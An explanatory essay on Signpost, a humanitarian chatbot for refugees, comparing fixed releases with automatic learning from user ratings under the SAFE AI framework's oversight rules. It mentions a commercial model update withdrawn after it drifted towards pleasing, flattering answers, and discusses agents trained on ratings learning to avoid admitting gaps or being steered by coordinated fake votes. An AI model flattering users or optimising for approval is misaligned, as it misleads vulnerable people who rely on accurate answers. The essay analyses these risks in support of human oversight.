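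Signpost is not strictly frozen, however, because its articles change whenever staff edit them, and a chatbot that searches a database can use the new text without a new release. Local organisations vet the information to keep it up to date and sensitive to people's circumstances, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). Under the early specification, the chatbot would also fall back on moderators' replies where the articles were unclear. If new replies entered the database automatically, one day's conversations would shape the next day's answers, but the specification does not explain how they would be added.

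The documents therefore describe a service whose staff update its information often and change its behaviour in planned steps. They date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may work differently. One planned project could make automatic learning easier to add. Signpost wanted a program to evaluate a share of conversations and cut the time staff spend on evaluation by 80%. In the roadmap, these evaluations are only a check on quality, but a developer could use the scores as a reward signal.

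### What the SAFE AI Framework asks

Aid agencies often work in countries that have no AI law. In *SAFE AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) offer these agencies a voluntary framework, with funding from the British government. They published the current version in May 2026, after consultations that included group discussions with 193 people in Kakuma refugee camp and a neighbouring settlement in Kenya. The framework sorts uses of AI into three tiers by risk. The highest tier covers systems that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information, so it would include an agent that answered refugees without review.

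Before launch, the organisation records which performance measures it will track and which values it considers acceptable. Without this baseline, later tests cannot detect drift. The organisation also names a person with the authority to pause, modify or shut down the system. Agents that take a series of actions on their own need defined limits, a full log and a tested way to stop them.

After launch, people review the outputs and action logs of generative and agentic systems every month. Busy or community-facing systems in the top two tiers also get a full reassessment at least every three months. Some events, including an update to the model or system, require immediate reassessment. If staff retrain a system after an incident, the new version needs the same level of review as a new deployment.

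These requirements would be hard to meet with a system that retrained itself every night. The monthly review would cover about 30 versions, and a log from the 3rd might reveal little about the version in use on the 23rd. Each update would also be a reason to reassess the system, but McElhinney and colleagues estimate that a middle-tier project typically takes one to two weeks to go through their process, by which time the system would have produced 7 to 14 newer versions. After an incident, staff would have to work out which version gave the harmful answer and stop the nightly training while they reviewed a replacement. The person with authority to pause the system would also need to know which earlier version was safe to restore.

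A team could still comply by saving every version, testing each one automatically against the baseline, and having people review the updating method instead of every result. American regulators accept something similar for medical devices, but SAFE AI has no procedure for approving future changes in advance.

The framework does not favour any architecture, including frozen systems. One of its examples is a flood-forecasting system that may need model updates as conditions change. Organisations that adopt the framework check their own compliance for now, because the independent audits are still being planned.

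### If Signpost learned from ratings

Suppose Signpost put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply and trained its agents on the ratings each night. Its documents do not propose this, but many commercial products collect such ratings, and collecting them would cost almost nothing.

The people with the most important information might never press either button. A woman who travels to a closed shelter may lose her phone, run out of credit or decide not to trust Signpost again. Imagine that 1,000 people receive advice, which helps 800 of them and harms 200. If 30% of those it helps give a thumbs-up and only 2% of those it harms come back to give a thumbs-down, the system receives 240 good ratings and 4 bad ones:

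| People harmed out of 1,000 | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 4 | 98% |
| 400 | 180 | 8 | 96% |

When the harm doubles, approval falls by less than three percentage points. The number of ratings falls by almost a quarter, which is a clearer warning, but a system trained to raise its approval would not respond to it. McElhinney and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation with no recorded incidents after a long period should question whether its reporting works.

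Many of the people who do respond will rate the reply before acting on it, so they can judge only how it reads. Japeto's *How do you know if your AI chatbot is actually working?* describes a Brazilian state government's chatbot that received many questions about services run by cities or the federal government. Users were frustrated when it correctly replied that it could not find these services, and like/dislike ratings alone would have counted those replies as failures. Signpost's agents are required to admit when the articles do not contain an answer, and training on ratings would gradually discourage this. OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update after the model similarly shifted towards pleasing answers. Signpost considered client satisfaction but did not make it one of its four dimensions of quality.

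The people using the service can also change within days. Suppose an agent has learned from 20,000 ratings by families who intend to stay in a city, and then 2,000 people who are only passing through arrive from another country. If 5% of them rate a reply, they add 100 ratings, or 0.5% of the total, and the agent keeps giving advice that suits the families. If it gave recent ratings much more weight, a handful of unusual responses could change its advice for everyone. Eva could discard test results after 14 days because Greece produced thousands of new ones every day, but a service for a newly displaced group doesn't receive ratings at that rate.

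Some ratings could be dishonest. A smuggler who profits from a false story about a border crossing could use 50 phones to approve replies that repeat it, and 50 votes would be a large share of the 240 or so in the example. Signpost could try to filter out such accounts, but refugees often share or change phones, so a strict filter would also remove genuine users.

Consent is also a problem. McElhinney and colleagues treat training a model on an aid service's data as a new use of that data, which requires the organisation to notify people again. They want people to be able to withdraw without penalty. Someone who needs a shelter that night is poorly placed to weigh up a notice about model training, and may fear that refusing will affect the help they get. It is also hard to honour a withdrawal once a conversation has influenced a model's weights.

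A bad update would do more harm here than in most products. A refugee who misses an asylum deadline because of a wrong answer may lose the right to a hearing, and one who follows bad advice about a route may be in physical danger. Exploration would expose some people to these risks without their knowledge.

Signpost could still benefit from ratings without training on them. Moderators could use a group of thumbs-down responses, or a sudden drop in responses from one town, to decide which conversations to read first. They could then phone the clinic or ask a local partner what had changed.

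### Updating facts and updating behaviour

When a registration office moves, the service needs the new address before the next release, because until then every family that asks goes to the wrong place. A staff member can easily check the correction by calling the office, and it affects only answers about that office.

A change in an agent's behaviour affects a much wider range of cases. If an agent becomes more willing to answer legal questions, the change affects people with expired visas, people in detention and parents in custody disputes. Staff can't establish whether it is safe with a single phone call, so they have to test it on many kinds of case and in several languages. A delay also usually does less harm, because moderators can handle the difficult questions in the meantime.

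| Change | Type | When to make it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registration office moves | Fact | Within hours | Ring the office |
| A flood closes a clinic | Fact | Remove the old entry at once, add an alternative when confirmed | Ask a local partner |
| Replies about deadlines confuse people | Behaviour | Next release | Test new wording with users |
| An agent starts answering legal questions without review | Behaviour | Only after a full trial | Specialists review many varied cases |

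Signpost's design makes this separation fairly easy. Most facts are in the articles, while the router, the standing rules, the final check and the language model determine how the agents behave. If several agents search the same articles, one correction reaches all of them. This advantage is lost if someone writes an office's address into an agent's rules, because correcting it then requires a new version of that agent. Training the language model on conversations would also remove the advantage, because the model's weights mix facts with behaviour.

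The system could respond automatically to users' reports about facts but leave staff to verify them. Suppose two people report within an hour that an office has moved. The system could stop giving out the address, tell anyone who asks that staff are checking it, and alert a moderator. If two people ask each hour and the check takes three hours, six people get this holding reply. They avoid a wasted journey if the report is true and lose up to three hours if it is false. The system would need a limit on how much information it could withdraw this way. Otherwise, an abusive husband could hide a women's shelter from everyone by reporting it closed.

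Some updates do not fit either category. The location of a women's shelter is a fact that staff should not publish quickly, or perhaps at all. A behavioural fault can be too urgent to wait for the next release, such as when an agent starts giving dangerous replies to users who mention suicide. The quickest safe response is to pause the agent and pass its messages to people. Staff can then test a new version before releasing it.

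Simulated clients might speed up that testing. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a United Nations University project on digital characters that imitate conversations with refugees. A team could test a new version with hundreds of these characters before any real person used it. But a character reflects its designers' idea of a refugee. McElhinney and colleagues found that communities notice failures that internal tests miss, such as misunderstandings in local languages and wrong assumptions about who has documents. They require communities to take part in testing systems in the top two tiers.

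### Two other humanitarian assistants

The American Red Cross's chatbot, Clara, follows rules people have written instead of composing replies with a language model. A rule-based chatbot cannot invent an address or drift towards flattery, and staff can read every rule before release. It can still give out an old address until someone changes it. It is also much less useful when someone asks a question its designers did not expect or describes several problems in one long message. Signpost's agents can handle more varied questions, but their replies need more checking.

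The International Rescue Committee's chatbot for teachers in places affected by crisis, aprendIA, has lower stakes than Signpost. In north-east Nigeria it grew from about 400 teachers to 4,700, and the IRC expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. A teacher can read a suggested lesson and reject it, or try it and see the same day whether the class followed. The feedback teachers can give is therefore closer to programmers' than to that of Signpost's clients, and learning from teachers' ratings would be less dangerous. The system could still learn the wrong thing if teachers gave the best ratings to lessons that kept a class quiet but taught it little.

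### What waiting costs

A fixed system can also do harm as its information goes out of date. In a speech about Signpost, the International Rescue Committee said that policies and services keep changing during a crisis, and that people without good information make dangerous decisions based on rumours. Checking each of Signpost's roughly 30,000 articles once a year would mean checking about 120 every working day, and an article could still become outdated the day after its check, for example if a clinic closed.

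The service has too few staff to keep up. The roadmap describes moderators who know only part of the library and sometimes risk citing old information, and messages that arrive in waves or outside working hours. When a question reveals a gap in the library, the person who asked must wait for an editor to write a new article. Signpost estimated that it served only about 3% of the world's displaced people. Since then, aid budgets have fallen sharply and agencies have cut many jobs. People who get no reply may turn to a commercial chatbot that nobody has tested for their situation, so an agency's caution does not necessarily protect them from bad AI advice.

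The IRC agrees that the sector should be careful but warns that "caution should not become paralysis". The shortage of staff is a strong reason to let well-tested agents answer some routine questions directly, but a weaker reason to let them learn automatically from those conversations, because a fixed agent can also reply outside office hours. Of the uses of automation that don't change how the agents behave, finding outdated facts would save the most staff time. Signpost already planned to count the searches that returned nothing to decide which articles to write, aiming to make its pilot library 25% more complete. It could also look for articles whose readers keep coming back with the same question, and have a moderator ring the offices they describe first.
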